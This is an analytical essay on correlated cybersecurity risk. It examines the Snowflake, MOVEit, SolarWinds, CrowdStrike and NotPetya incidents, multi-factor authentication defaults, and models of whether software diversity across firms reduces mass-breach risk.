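In August 2026 Connor Moucka, a Canadian, pleaded guilty to taking part in the Snowflake customer breaches. The Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* reports at least 165 compromised customers, more than $2.5 million in ransoms, more than $9.5 million in losses to the companies and at least 100 million people affected. SOCRadar's *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty, Faces 32 Years* (2026) notes that the 165 organizations notified in 2024 may not be the same as the 165 in the plea.

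One gang was evidently behind the Snowflake breaches, but the victims also shared a weak setting. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the hackers targeted stolen logins for accounts that did not enforce multi-factor authentication. Nobody outside Snowflake knows how common that setting was among customers who escaped, because the company would not give Cybersecurity Dive the figure. The setting still probably mattered a great deal. If one customer account in ten had used multi-factor authentication and it had made no difference, about 16 of the 165 victims should have had it, but Mandiant lists its absence as common to the thefts.

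### Who was responsible

In a joint statement quoted by CIO Dive, Snowflake, Mandiant and the security company CrowdStrike called the thefts a campaign against users with single-factor sign-in. They said they had found no flaw or breach in Snowflake's own systems. The intruder had also entered a former Snowflake employee's demo accounts, which had no second factor either but held no sensitive data.

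Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were harsher in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2024). They wrote that the victims' unchanged passwords, missing network limits and unused multi-factor authentication seemed to reflect gross negligence. They also complained that Snowflake and its clients had avoided direct responsibility, and asked Snowflake why it had not enforced multi-factor authentication or noticed the thefts in time.

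The customers could protect themselves by changing old passwords, limiting where sign-ins came from, or sending their staff through a company-wide sign-in system that required a second factor. But according to Cybersecurity Dive, users had to enroll in Snowflake's own multi-factor authentication themselves until July 2024, when Snowflake gave administrators a way to require it of everyone. Before then, a security department that relied on Snowflake's own login could only ask its colleagues to enroll.

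Much of the disagreement over blame goes away once $p$, a customer's own chance of being breached, is separated from $r$, the correlation between breaches. Each customer largely controlled its own $p$ but not $r$, because no customer could change or even see another's settings. Only Snowflake could act on all the accounts, so the case against it is stronger for the size of the event than for any single theft.

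Snowflake had a good reason to move slowly in requiring a second factor from existing customers, since the requirement would have broken programs they depended on. That is its best defense, but it doesn't cover new accounts, where nothing depends on the password yet. Snowflake learned of the attacks on May 23, 2024 and had changed the default for new accounts by October, so the change can't have been very difficult.

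### What Microsoft's change of default achieved

Microsoft changed a similar default earlier, and for far more customers. Its business customers sign in through a directory service that gives each organization a separate space, called a *tenant*. The service had offered multi-factor authentication since 2014. Alex Weinert, who ran identity security at Microsoft, reported in *Introducing security defaults* (2020) that despite heavy promotion, only about 9% of organizational users ever encountered it, by the most optimistic measure.

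In October 2019 Microsoft began switching on a package called security defaults in new tenants. It requires everyone to register for a second factor, which users need mainly when they sign in from a new device or app. It also blocks older sign-in methods, which don't support one. By January 2020 more than 60,000 new tenants had security defaults. Only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to use Microsoft's Conditional Access, which lets administrators write their own sign-in rules.

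The difference between 9% and about 99% is much larger than the one in the invented example. The comparison isn't quite fair because the first figure counts users and the second counts organizations, nearly all of them a few months old. Still, most of the organizations that opted out did so to get more control, which suggests that few objected to the protection itself.

By May 2022, more than 30 million organizations had security defaults. Weinert (2022) wrote in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that they suffered 80% less compromise than "the overall tenant population". This is an odd comparison group because, read literally, the phrase includes those 30 million organizations, as well as careful ones on Conditional Access and old tenants with no second factor.

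Counting the protected organizations on both sides makes the effect look smaller than it is. Let $f$ be the share of all tenants on security defaults, and set the average rate of compromise to 1. The protected tenants then have a rate of 0.2, and the rate for the rest must be

$$\frac{1-0.2f}{1-f}.$$

Weinert does not give $f$. If it were one half, the other tenants would have a rate of 1.8, and the protected tenants' rate would be 89% lower than theirs instead of 80%.

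Selection could bias the figure in either direction. Microsoft gave security defaults to new tenants, including trial ones, which often have few accounts, little to steal and passwords that criminals have had less time to collect, so they would suffer fewer break-ins under any setting. Organizations whose old software didn't work with the package also left the group or never joined it. These effects would exaggerate the benefit. But organizations that stay on the defaults often have no IT staff, and Weinert describes these as the most vulnerable. The best-defended organizations move to Conditional Access, which lowers the average break-in rate used for comparison. These effects would make the benefit look too small. Nobody can tell from the published numbers which bias is larger.

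Weinert's 2022 post also reports that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lack multi-factor authentication. Most accounts lacked it anyway, so this figure alone doesn't show how much it helps. But if 9% of users had a second factor, as in 2020, and they made up at most 0.1% of the hacked accounts, their risk was about a hundredth of everyone else's.

That would be a 99% reduction, which is hard to reconcile with 80%. Part of the gap may be that security defaults don't ask for the second factor at every sign-in. Another part is probably that the 9% were unusual. While the protection was optional, the people who had it tended to work for organizations that were also careful about security in other ways, which lowered their risk further. Most organizations on security defaults never chose the protection, so the 80% is the better guide to what a changed default does for a whole population, even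 though it covers the entire package. In Microsoft's data from before the package existed, turning off old sign-in methods was associated with a 67% lower risk.

In 2022 Microsoft began extending security defaults to tenants created before October 2019. It started with the tenants that looked easiest to move, those that did not use Conditional Access, had never tried security defaults and were not actively using old sign-in software. Their administrators could postpone the change for up to 14 days or refuse it. The rollout could have produced much better evidence if Microsoft had chosen the order at random, because the tenants still waiting would have been a fair comparison group.

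### Moving the existing customers

Snowflake also started with the easier cases. It made multi-factor authentication the default for human users in accounts created from October 2024, but exempted programs that sign in by themselves. Late that year it announced that by November 2025 it would block password-only sign-ins for everyone, including existing customers and programs.

Snowflake postponed its deadline for ending sign-ins that require only a password. In May 2025 it exempted tools outside its own web interface, such as the programs analysts use to chart data, until March 2026 (Snowflake, 2025). It later set the final date to August 2026, then in October 2025 moved it to October 2026. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* attributes the last change to customers' complaints that the timetable was too complex.

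Existing customers are harder to move off passwords mainly because most sign-ins to Snowflake come from software, which can't approve a request on a phone. Each program needs another method, often a pair of cryptographic keys, and somebody has to find every place where the old password is stored. Snowflake told Cybersecurity Dive that this typically takes a customer up to a year. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) acknowledges that in large accounts the change may not be "as simple as flipping a switch".

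Keboola, whose data service is built partly on Snowflake, told customers in *Action Required* (2026) that an old password-based workspace might be feeding a live process even if no one ever logged in to it directly. One of Keboola's own tools still created, by default, the kind of user that Snowflake was eliminating.

Forgotten human accounts pose a different problem, because if a user has a password but has never registered a second factor, whoever signs in first can register one. Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub* warns that an intruder with the password could do this. Requiring multi-factor authentication therefore does little to protect an account whose owner has left the company and whose password was stolen in 2020. Such accounts accumulate over time, so the customers who are hardest to move to the new rule are also likely to have the most stolen passwords still usable.

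Changing the default for new accounts also takes a long time to reach most customers. If a supplier's number of customers grows 20% a year and nobody leaves, those who joined before the change still make up about 70% of the total two years later.

October 2026 was the end of a phased enforcement period, which began in August according to SOCRadar. Snowflake assigned each account its own date between August and October, and administrators could extend theirs. Keboola scheduled its accounts for September 7, 9 and 14, having moved them from August to avoid disruptions during vacations. Trial accounts, and the reader accounts through which a customer shares data with outsiders, can still use a password alone. Snowflake had not disclosed how many customers relied on passwords before enforcement, so outsiders have no baseline for judging how many still did when the period ended.

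Staggering the dates helped keep the fix from causing a correlated failure. If Snowflake had blocked every password at the same hour, all the customers who had overlooked a program that still used one would have lost that program at the same time. But the slower schedule let old passwords work for another year.

Settings that are safe now will also need replacing. Microsoft has often used a code sent by text message or a phone call as the second factor, and is dropping both from February 1, 2027 in favor of methods that are harder to phish. According to Penn State's *Changes coming to strengthen multifactor authentication protections* (2026), users there who still rely on texts or calls have been prompted to switch at sign-in since September 1, and can click "Not now" to postpone the prompt for 24 hours.

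## Suppliers connected to many customers

An organization can install every patch on time, require a second login factor from every employee, and still have its data stolen because a company it hired did neither. In 2023 Colorado State University learned that thieves had exposed its data at six companies through the same file-transfer program, which the university itself did not use.

A supplier's failure can reach its customers because the supplier holds their data, has access to their systems, or makes a product they can't work without. Often far fewer customers are harmed than exposed, and the share harmed largely determines $r$, the correlation between customers. The formula for a shared flaw also works here if $q$ is the chance that the supplier fails in a given year and $u$ is the share of its customers that the failure harms. When failures are rare, $r$ is nearly equal to $u$. For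 example, if a supplier fails one year in fifty and each failure harms 40% of its customers, each customer's yearly chance of harm, $p$, is only 0.8%, but $r$ is about 0.4.

### Data in the supplier's hands: MOVEit

MOVEit Transfer, sold by the US company Progress Software, is a program for sending large or confidential files. Customers usually install it on a server that faces the internet so that outsiders can deliver and collect files. In May 2023 a criminal group called Clop began using a flaw that Progress did not know about. The flaw let someone without an account put database commands in a web request and then download the stored files.

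Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* dates the thefts from at least May 27. Progress Software (2023) reported that it learned of the problem from a customer's support call and warned all its MOVEit customers on May 30. The patch came out the next day. Clop copied files and demanded money for not publishing them, but did not lock them.

Censys, which scans the internet, found more than 3,000 MOVEit servers exposed before the patch. Cybersecurity Dive counts over 2,700 victims, 84% of them reached through a vendor. The other 430 or so presumably ran MOVEit themselves, although Cybersecurity Dive puts the number of customers hit directly at "at least 100". The 430 are equal to about 14% of the number of exposed servers, but this ratio is rough because one organization can have several servers.

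The other servers seem to have escaped because Clop ran out of time. Researchers traced all the thefts to late May, and Insurance Journal (2023) quotes a US cybersecurity official saying that many organizations installed the patch before anyone could use the flaw against them.

The remaining 2,300 or so victims had given their data to someone else. PBI Research Services, which checks for deaths among members of pension plans, ran a MOVEit server. The theft from that server exposed at least 63 organizations, and nine of those held records for other organizations. The consulting firm Milliman accounted for more than 200 further victims and the pension company TIAA for more than 60. In total, the theft from PBI's server led to at least 354 victims. Emsisoft describes cases in which a victim's vendor used a contractor whose subcontractor used MOVEit.

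The National Student Clearinghouse, which verifies enrollment and degrees, exposed data from 1,009 colleges, more than a third of all known victims. That was about 28% of the roughly 3,600 colleges it works with.

A widely used program raises $N$, the number of possible victims, in the attacker's condition $N \times u \times g > C$, and a server that holds records for hundreds of organizations raises $g$, the gain per victim. Clop had attacked three other file-transfer products since 2020, so it probably understood this. By June 2024 Emsisoft had counted 2,773 affected organizations and 95.8 million affected people, with some people counted more than once.

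Hardly anyone could have measured this exposure beforehand. Colorado State told Cybersecurity Dive that it had no indication it used more vendors than other institutions. Progress Software (2024) said in its annual report that MOVEit Transfer sends back no data that would let the company track customers' use of it. In early 2024, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the failure had had minimal financial effect on Progress, although the company faced about 118 class-action lawsuits and several government inquiries.

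### A trusted path into customers' systems: SolarWinds

Orion, made by the Texas company SolarWinds, monitors an organization's network and reports faults. It needs broad access to the other machines, which also makes it a good place for a spy to hide. In 2019 intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the system that SolarWinds used to turn source code into finished software. Between March and June 2020 SolarWinds sent out updates that contained a *back door*, a hidden way in. The updates carried the company's genuine digital signature, so customers' computers accepted them.

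The back door in SolarWinds' Orion software reached customers through updates, so those who had fallen behind on updating escaped it. An ordinary flaw instead endangers the firms that update late. SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in December 2020 that it had notified about 33,000 Orion customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 had installed an affected version.

Once installed, the back door waited up to two weeks and then reported which organization it had reached. In most cases the intruders went no further. In February 2021 the White House said they had gone on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, around 0.6% of those who installed the update. SolarWinds later put the number at fewer than 100 customers.

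The ratio is so low because the intruders were spies, who had no use for a small firm's files, and each further intrusion made discovery more likely. The security firm FireEye eventually discovered the campaign while investigating a break-in to its own systems. For most customers, $g$ was therefore negative from the spies' point of view, and the customers' own defenses had little to do with the low ratio.

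A ransomware gang, or a government that wanted to do damage, could have made much more use of 18,000 back doors. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence planted NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware, in an update to Ukrainian tax software. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, write that most companies operating in Ukraine were infected as a result. An insurer that treated 0.6% as the normal ratio for a compromised update would be assuming that the next intruder will be as selective as the last.

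Attackers can also reach a supplier's customers with stolen access tokens. In 2025 intruders took tokens from Drift, a sales chat tool owned by the software company Salesloft. A token lets one program into another without a password, so a second login factor does not stop someone who steals it. The intruders used the tokens to copy data from accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep records about their own customers. Nudge Security, which sells monitoring of such connections, estimates that hundreds of organizations had data stolen. There is no public count of the firms that had connected Drift to Salesforce, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of them were affected.

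### An update that stops the customers: CrowdStrike

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting intruders. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, most of which could not restart properly.

Falcon runs in the core of Windows so that it can monitor every other program. It regularly receives small files that describe new methods of attack. One of these files made Falcon look for a 21st value when its own code supplied only 20, so Falcon read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the file because of a separate bug.

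CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed computers could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so someone had to start each one in a repair mode and delete the file by hand. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

Microsoft estimated that the crash hit less than 1% of all Windows machines, but Falcon's users include many airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike had about 29,000 customers and said they included nearly 300 of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and insures against their failure, estimated that the crash disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500, or roughly 125 companies. On those figures, it disrupted about 40% of CrowdStrike's Fortune 500 customers. Parametrix estimated these companies' direct losses, excluding Microsoft's, at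 $5.4 billion.

The ratio was high because the file went to every Windows machine that was online during those 78 minutes and running a recent version of Falcon, rather than to chosen targets. It hit machines that run around the clock but missed American office laptops that were switched off for the night.

Many customers had set Falcon to stay a version or two behind the newest release, but this gave them little protection because the setting covered only the program, not the small files CrowdStrike also sent out. CrowdStrike has since begun sending these files out in stages and has given customers some control over when they arrive.

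| Case | Exposed | Harmed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOVEit: thefts from customers' own servers | More than 3,000 servers | About 430 organizations | About 14% |
| National Student Clearinghouse: thefts of its clients' records | About 3,600 colleges | 1,009 colleges | About 28% |
| SolarWinds: back door in an update | Fewer than 18,000 organizations | About 110 organizations | About 0.6% |
| CrowdStrike: faulty update | Nearly 300 of the Fortune 500 | About 125 of them | About 40% |

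The table mixes servers, clients and installations, so differences of a few points between rows aren't meaningful. The gap between SolarWinds and CrowdStrike is too large to explain that way. Both companies sent a harmful update to thousands of customers who trusted them, but the share harmed differed by a factor of more than 60.

The CrowdStrike crash was a correlated failure but not a breach by the definition used here, since no outsider got in. CrowdStrike's Falcon software probably lowers each customer's chance of a breach, but it also created a small chance that all the customers' systems would fail on the same morning.

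### How many breaches involve a supplier

Three well-known cases cannot show how common such failures are. The most quoted figure comes from Verizon, the US telecommunications company, which compiles breach records from almost a hundred contributors every year. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, and 48% of them involved a third party, up from 30% a year earlier. The share the year before that was 15%, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

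Verizon's definition is broad. It includes breaches at a vendor that held the victim's data, thefts through the victim's own account with a vendor (as at Snowflake), and intrusions through a vendor's connection to the victim's systems. It also includes breaches that exploited a flaw in software the victim had bought, which covers most cases where a firm failed to install a patch.

Software flaws probably make up a large part of the 48%. Attackers got in through them in 31% of the roughly 20,000 breaches that did not result from employees' errors or misuse. These were about 28% of all breaches, and Verizon counts the majority of them as third-party breaches. "The majority" could mean anything from half to nearly all, so software flaws would account for between 14 and 28 of the 48 percentage points.

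Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that 61% of breaches in manufacturing involved a third party and 38% began with a software flaw. The corresponding shares were 40% and 34% in education, 34% and 22% in finance, and 32% and 20% in healthcare. The four industries rank in the same order on both measures.

The rise in the third-party share of breaches from 30% to 48% also comes partly from how breaches are counted. The share that began with an exploited flaw went from 20% to 31% over the same year, which could explain up to about 10 of the 18 points. Verizon also increased its bulk collection of data from large extortion and espionage campaigns. These campaigns often go through one product or supplier, so collecting more of them would raise the third-party share even if such breaches had not become more common.

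Michel Benaroch found a lower figure in a smaller and more uniform sample. In *Third-party induced cyber incidents* (2021), he studied 1,397 incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020, and fewer than a fifth came through a third party. Because he was measuring how share prices react when a firm discloses an incident, the sample leaves out private firms, schools and government agencies, which made up many of the MOVEit victims. It also includes years when companies kept much more of their data on their own machines.

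Neither share gives any information about $r$. Verizon's 48% is about 10,700 breaches, which could have come from 10,700 suppliers that each failed one customer, or from 20 suppliers that each failed more than 500. The share would be the same, but the yearly totals would vary far more in the second case.

$r$ depends on how concentrated the suppliers are. SecurityScorecard, working with the consulting firm McKinsey, reported in 2024 that 150 companies provide 90% of the technology products and services it detects across the internet, and that 15 companies provide 62%. SecurityScorecard sells ratings of suppliers' security, and most figures of this kind come from firms that sell monitoring and gain from customers' concern. The figure may still be accurate, but it covers only what a scan can detect from outside, such as web servers and cloud services. PBI would never appear near the top of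 such a list, because its importance lay in whose records it held.

### Contagion and common cause

Supply chains can produce both contagion and common causes, and the resulting lists of victims may look alike. The theft at PBI, for example, was a common cause for Milliman's clients, because Clop stole the records once, from one server that already held their data. It resembles contagion because the clients were connected to PBI through Milliman.

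The difference affects how the yearly total behaves. Suppose each failure sets off $b$ others on average, each of which can set off more, and that $b$ is below 1. One initial failure then leads to $1/(1-b)$ failures in total. If the number that each one sets off follows a Poisson distribution, the variance of the yearly total is

$$\frac{1}{(1-b)^2}$$

times what it would be if failures were independent. With $b=0.5$ that is 4 times the variance, or twice the standard deviation. For 1,000 firms with an average of 10 failures a year, the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 6.

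This multiplier does not depend on the number of firms. If an insurer expands from 1,000 such firms to 10,000, the average rises to 100 failures and the standard deviation to 20, so the standard deviation falls from 63% of the average to 20%. With a common cause and $r=0.01$, the same expansion reduced that percentage only from 104% to 100%. Contagion between firms with a few partners each makes bad years worse, but an insurer can still reduce its relative risk by covering more firms. Covering more firms helps little against a common cause, because it harms a fixed share of them however many there are.

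When a firm has a very large number of customers, failures that spread from it are statistically the same as failures from a common cause. For example, adding colleges to a portfolio also adds clients of the National Student Clearinghouse, so the number of failures the Clearinghouse can set off grows with the portfolio.

To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know who was connected to whom. Crosignani and colleagues had this information for NotPetya. The program got into multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries and spread through their networks by itself, using a flaw in Windows and passwords it found on infected machines. Microsoft had already published a patch for the flaw, but NotPetya could take passwords from one unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones.

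Crosignani and colleagues found eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that reported damage and for which they had data on business partners. The eight, which included the shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Merck, reported losses of about $1.8 billion. The researchers then identified 233 customers and 320 suppliers of these companies, which could be harmed without being infected themselves. A Maersk customer whose computers still worked could be unable to ship its goods.

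They compared the change in these firms' profits with the change at similar firms that had no link to the eight. In their example, one maker of medical equipment ships with Maersk and another of the same size ships with Evergreen, which NotPetya did not hit. A problem affecting the whole industry would have hurt both, so a gap in profits that opens only after June 2017 suggests that the link with Maersk was the cause.

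Customers' operating profits fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the comparison firms, about a quarter of the median firm's profits. Profits dropped by 2.9% of assets among customers with at most four suppliers in the affected supplier's industry, but did not drop among those with five or more. The customers' own customers showed no significant effect, so the harm seems not to have spread beyond direct customers.

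The study's best-known figure, a $7.3 billion loss among customers, or four times the direct damage, is much less secure. The study's published averages for firm size and profitability reproduce it almost exactly if each customer lost 1.3% *of its profits*, but the regression found a loss of 1.3% *of assets*. Applied to the same averages, that would mean well over $100 billion a year, which is hard to believe after $1.8 billion of direct damage. The estimate gives small and very large customers equal weight, so it probably does not hold for the very large ones, which own most of the assets. The evidence that losses spread to customers is decent, but the fourfold multiplier is not safe to reuse.

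The finding that suppliers escaped is also uncertain. Their estimated loss of 0.5% of assets (standard error 0.4 percentage points) is not statistically significant, but the margin of error extends to about 1.3%, the same as the estimated loss for customers. The data therefore can't rule out that suppliers were hurt as badly.

Suppliers clearly did suffer in a later case, when a 2025 attack halted production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks. Kiteworks' *60% Third-Party Breach Surge Demands Control Plane* puts the number of affected organizations in the carmaker's supply chain at about 5,000. The British government supported the carmaker and its suppliers with loans. A parts maker whose main buyer stops ordering may have nobody else to sell to, just as the worst-hit customers in the NotPetya study had few other firms to buy from.

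In the months after NotPetya, customers of the eight companies took on 13% to 15% more new suppliers in the affected industries than comparison firms did. Most of the increase came from customers that previously had few suppliers. The following year, the eight companies' customers were also more likely to drop the supplier that had failed them.

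## Whether variety between firms lowers the risk

A firm that adds suppliers, as those customers did, protects itself against the failure of any one of them. In their 2003 report on Microsoft, Geer and his co-authors called instead for variety between firms, which can make a mass breach less likely while making each firm less safe.

### A hundred firms with one product or five

Suppose 100 firms run the same product, and each year there is a 2% chance that attackers find a flaw in it and breach all 100. Now suppose the same firms are split evenly among five products, whose makers are smaller and have less money for security. Each product therefore has a 3% chance each year that attackers find a flaw in it and breach all 20 of its users. The five products fail independently.

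Each firm is safer with the single product. Its own chance of a breach, $p$, is 2% instead of 3%, and the average number of breaches is two a year instead of three. But with five products, at least half the firms suffer a breach in the same year only if three or more products fail, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.03^k\,0.97^{5-k}\approx 0.026\%.$$

A mass breach comes about once in 50 years with one product and once in about 3,900 years with five.

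No firm has a reason to switch from the common product on its own, because switching raises its risk by half and the chance of a mass breach does not fall until more than half the firms have switched.

The benefit also depends on the products being truly separate. Suppose all five contain the same library, which has a 1% yearly chance of a flaw that breaches every firm, and the products' own code accounts for the rest of the 3%. The chance that at least half the firms suffer a breach is then about 1%, so variety only halves the chance of a mass breach instead of making it 78 times smaller. Adding more products would not bring the chance below 1%, even if every firm had its own program, as long as all of them were built on that library.

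| | One product | Five products | Five products, one shared library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's yearly chance, $p$ | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Average correlation between firms, $r$ | 1 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Chance that at least 20 firms suffer a breach | 2% | 14% | 11% |
| Chance that at least 40 do | 2% | 0.85% | 1.4% |
| Chance that at least 50 do | 2% | 0.026% | 1.0% |

Variety raises the risk in the third row of figures, where the failure of a fifth of the firms is already a disaster and having five products makes disasters seven times as frequent. A failure of about that size can be a disaster. CrowdStrike had only 18.5% of its market a year before its faulty update, according to The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages*, and experts soon called the crash the largest IT outage in history.

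Which arrangement is better overall depends on how much harm a mass breach does. If 100 breaches at once do no more harm than 100 scattered over the years, the single product is better, because it averages two breaches a year and the five products average three. The five products are better only if a year in which at least half the firms fail does extra harm equal to more than about 51 ordinary breaches, which would make 100 simultaneous breaches about one and a half times as bad as 100 separate ones. With the shared library, simultaneous breaches would have to be twice as bad.

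Simultaneous failures are probably worse than separate ones, because the victims and their customers have no alternative to switch to. After NotPetya, having several suppliers would not have protected customers if all of them had stopped. But nobody has a good estimate of how much worse simultaneous failures are. Lawfare quotes Harry Coker, then the US national cyber director, complaining that there is little literature on the gap between the cyber risk that a business has an interest in reducing and the risk that society has an interest in reducing.

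### How much rival products share

The table's second and third columns differ only in the shared library, so it matters how often real competitors have the same flaw. In *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2009), Han, Gao and Deng reviewed the 6,340 flaws published in 2007, concentrating on the 2,627 in application software, such as browsers and word processors. These flaws affected 1,825 products, all but 25 of which had a substitute that did the same job.

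Only 69 of the entries, or 2.6%, described a flaw that also existed in a competing product. After duplicates were merged, 29 distinct flaws remained. Exploits were found for 20 of these, and in 14 cases the same exploit also worked on the competing products.

Suppose 2.6% of each product's risk in the 100-firm example came from flaws shared by all five products. The chance that at least half the firms suffer a breach would then be about 0.1%, a twentieth of the chance with one product. This is a pessimistic reading of the 2.6%, since most flaws shared by two competitors probably aren't present in all five.

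Other features of the study make variety look better than it is. Han and colleagues put the 173 flaws in programming languages and libraries in a separate category, although these flaws can turn up in many competing products at once. They also identified shared flaws by similar wording in the published descriptions, so they would have missed one that two companies described differently. And programmers in 2007 had less ready-made code to build on than they do now. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in their research review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that separately written programs do not fail independently even without a common library.

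So a count of products is a poor measure of variety. In *A Fragility Metric for Software Diversity*, Mansourzadeh, Somayaji and Jaskolka (2024) instead propose measuring how much of a population a vulnerable component could affect, taking into account that components are made of other components. In the 100-firm example, no product reaches more than 20 firms, but the library reaches all 100.

Han and colleagues also found that running the same program on different operating systems can be an easier way to add variety. Nearly half of the application products ran on several operating systems. More than 80% of their flaws were likely to exist in every version, but the attack code usually differed between versions. Two firms that run the same program on Windows and on Linux may therefore have the same flaw but be vulnerable to different exploits, so attacking both would take more work.

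### When mixing pays inside one firm

In the best-known model of the problem, from Chen, Kataria and Krishnan's *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management* (2011), a single firm can install one program on all $N$ computers in its network or divide them between two. Attackers hit the first program $a$ times a year and the second $ma$ times, where $m$ depends on the programs' market shares. Of these attacks, $ca$ use a flaw that both programs have. Each computer that an attack can reach fails with probability $\pi$.

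Chen and colleagues show that the more flaws the two programs share, the more closely their failures are correlated. The shared flaws do not change the average number of failures, however. If a share $x$ of the computers runs the first program, their formula for the failures per attack, multiplied by the number of attacks, simplifies to

$$aN\pi\,[x+m(1-x)]$$

failures a year, and $c$ has dropped out. When attackers hit both programs equally often ($m=1$), $x$ drops out too. Mixing then has no effect on how many computers fail in the long run, only on how many fail together.

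That matters because the firm has a limited number of people to repair them. Suppose one technician repairs one computer an hour, and attackers hit each program once a year, taking down every computer that runs it. With one program on 100 computers, the first is down for one hour and the last for 100, so total downtime is 5,050 hours. With two programs that share no flaws, each on 50 computers, the total is 2,550 hours, about half as much, although 100 computers still fail every year. If a fifth of the attacks on each program also hit the other, the average rises to 3,050 hours, and if all of them do, it returns to 5,050.

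A related working paper, *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, contrasts diversifying software with diversifying investments. An investor who diversifies gets the same average return with less variation, which appeals only to people who dislike risk. A firm that diversifies its software can also lower its average loss, so diversifying makes sense even for a firm that is indifferent to risk.

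Mixing two programs stops helping a firm when attackers prefer one of them too strongly. Chen and colleagues prove that a mixed network is better for any risk-averse firm if the two programs have comparable attack rates. In the example with the technician, mixing remains better than using only the first program until the second suffers almost three times as many attacks as the first. If half of the attacks on the first program also work on the second, the limit falls to about twice as many.

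Their model measures losses in downtime, so a firm with half its computers down loses about half as much as one with all of them down. But an intruder may need only one weak computer to steal a firm's records. For data theft, the mixed network with no shared flaws is worse, because it gives attackers two ways to break in each year instead of one.

Variety inside each firm can even make the firms more alike. If all 100 firms in the earlier example ran all five products, and a flaw in any of them let an intruder in, each firm would have a 14% chance of a breach each year, and all 100 would be breached together. Banks have a similar problem. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, written after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, notes that a bank lowers its own chance of failure by spreading its investments. But when many banks spread them in the same way, they hold much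 the same assets and are more likely to fail together.

### Geer's two paths

Geer wrote in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005) that an organization can embrace a monoculture because identical machines let it manage risk very consistently, or run from it "in the name of survivability."

Geer leaned toward variety. He estimated that about 30% of the laptops at security conferences were Macs and 35% ran Linux, so there was practically no chance of a failure spreading through the whole room. He cited work by Sean Gorman at George Mason University in which the danger rose sharply once 43% of the machines communicating with each other ran the same platform. For a company of 5,000 people with identical computers, he calculated that a 1-in-7,200 chance of infection per person gave even odds of at least one infection, which he assumed would then spread to everyone.

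One of his other estimates is ten times too high. He started from 30,000 newly hijacked computers a day, 100 days until the owner repairs each one, and 200 million computers worldwide, and concluded that criminals might control 15% of them, but those figures give 1.5%.

According to Geer, there was no rush to diversify. Ten days after the 2003 report, members of Congress questioned the Department of Homeland Security's technology chief about monoculture, but the department still ended up with more than 200,000 desktops all running Microsoft software.

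Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, made the business case against variety. In InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, he argued that a company with several operating systems has to deal with the security problems of all of them and pay to support them. Of the 29 warnings that the Computer Emergency Response Team had issued the year before, 16 concerned Linux or other open-source products. He recommended installing patches promptly and using firewalls instead.

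Gartenberg and Geer mostly answered different questions. Gartenberg's argument is about $p$ for a company that mixes systems, and it is sound within that scope. Geer was concerned with what happens when everyone's systems fail together, and he told InternetNews that a monoculture of Linux would be just as bad.

Geer's two paths also leave out the arrangement in the 100-firm example, where each firm standardizes on one product but different firms choose different products. Each firm gets consistent management, and the population gets survivability. This arrangement is hard to bring about because a company's managers can decide to standardize, but nobody is in a position to decide that companies should differ from each other.

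### Studies of firms that standardize

The most direct evidence for standardizing comes from Chu and Cavusoglu's *The Role of Enterprise Systems Sourcing on Cybersecurity Breaches* (2025). They followed 1,783 large US public firms from 2007 to 2017, during which 242 of the firms suffered a total of 1,019 breaches. For each of four types of business software (accounting, personnel, customer records and supply chains), they measured how far a firm's offices bought from the same vendor. They report that firms with fewer vendors had fewer breaches, and they argue that this is because such systems are easier to manage. For example, SAP publishes security fixes every month and Oracle every quarter, so a firm that uses both has two schedules to keep up with.

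The result is fragile. In the ordinary regression, the number of vendors had no clear relation to total breaches (coefficient 0.22, standard error 0.39). It was related only to the 240 or so breaches that came from inside the firm.

The effect on all breaches appeared after Chu and Cavusoglu applied an *instrument*, a variable that should affect a firm's breaches only through its choice of vendors. They used the concentration of vendors among other companies in the same industry. The instrument was weak, with a test statistic of 6.22 where researchers usually want at least 10. Weak instruments can produce greatly inflated estimates, and this one seems to have done so. Taken literally, the coefficient of −25.3 means that a firm one standard deviation more standardized than another suffers 99% fewer breaches, which is not credible for a decision about accounting software.

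The instrument is also doubtful because the vendors that a firm's competitors use may directly affect the firm's own breaches. Ottonello and Rizzo's results suggest that attackers favor popular suppliers, and a supplier with many customers in an industry may also defend them better.

Multiplying the two stages of the calculation gives a more believable estimate, that firms had about a quarter fewer breaches where vendor concentration in their industry was one standard deviation higher. If that pattern is real, it fits the 100-firm example, in which sharing a product lowers each firm's $p$.

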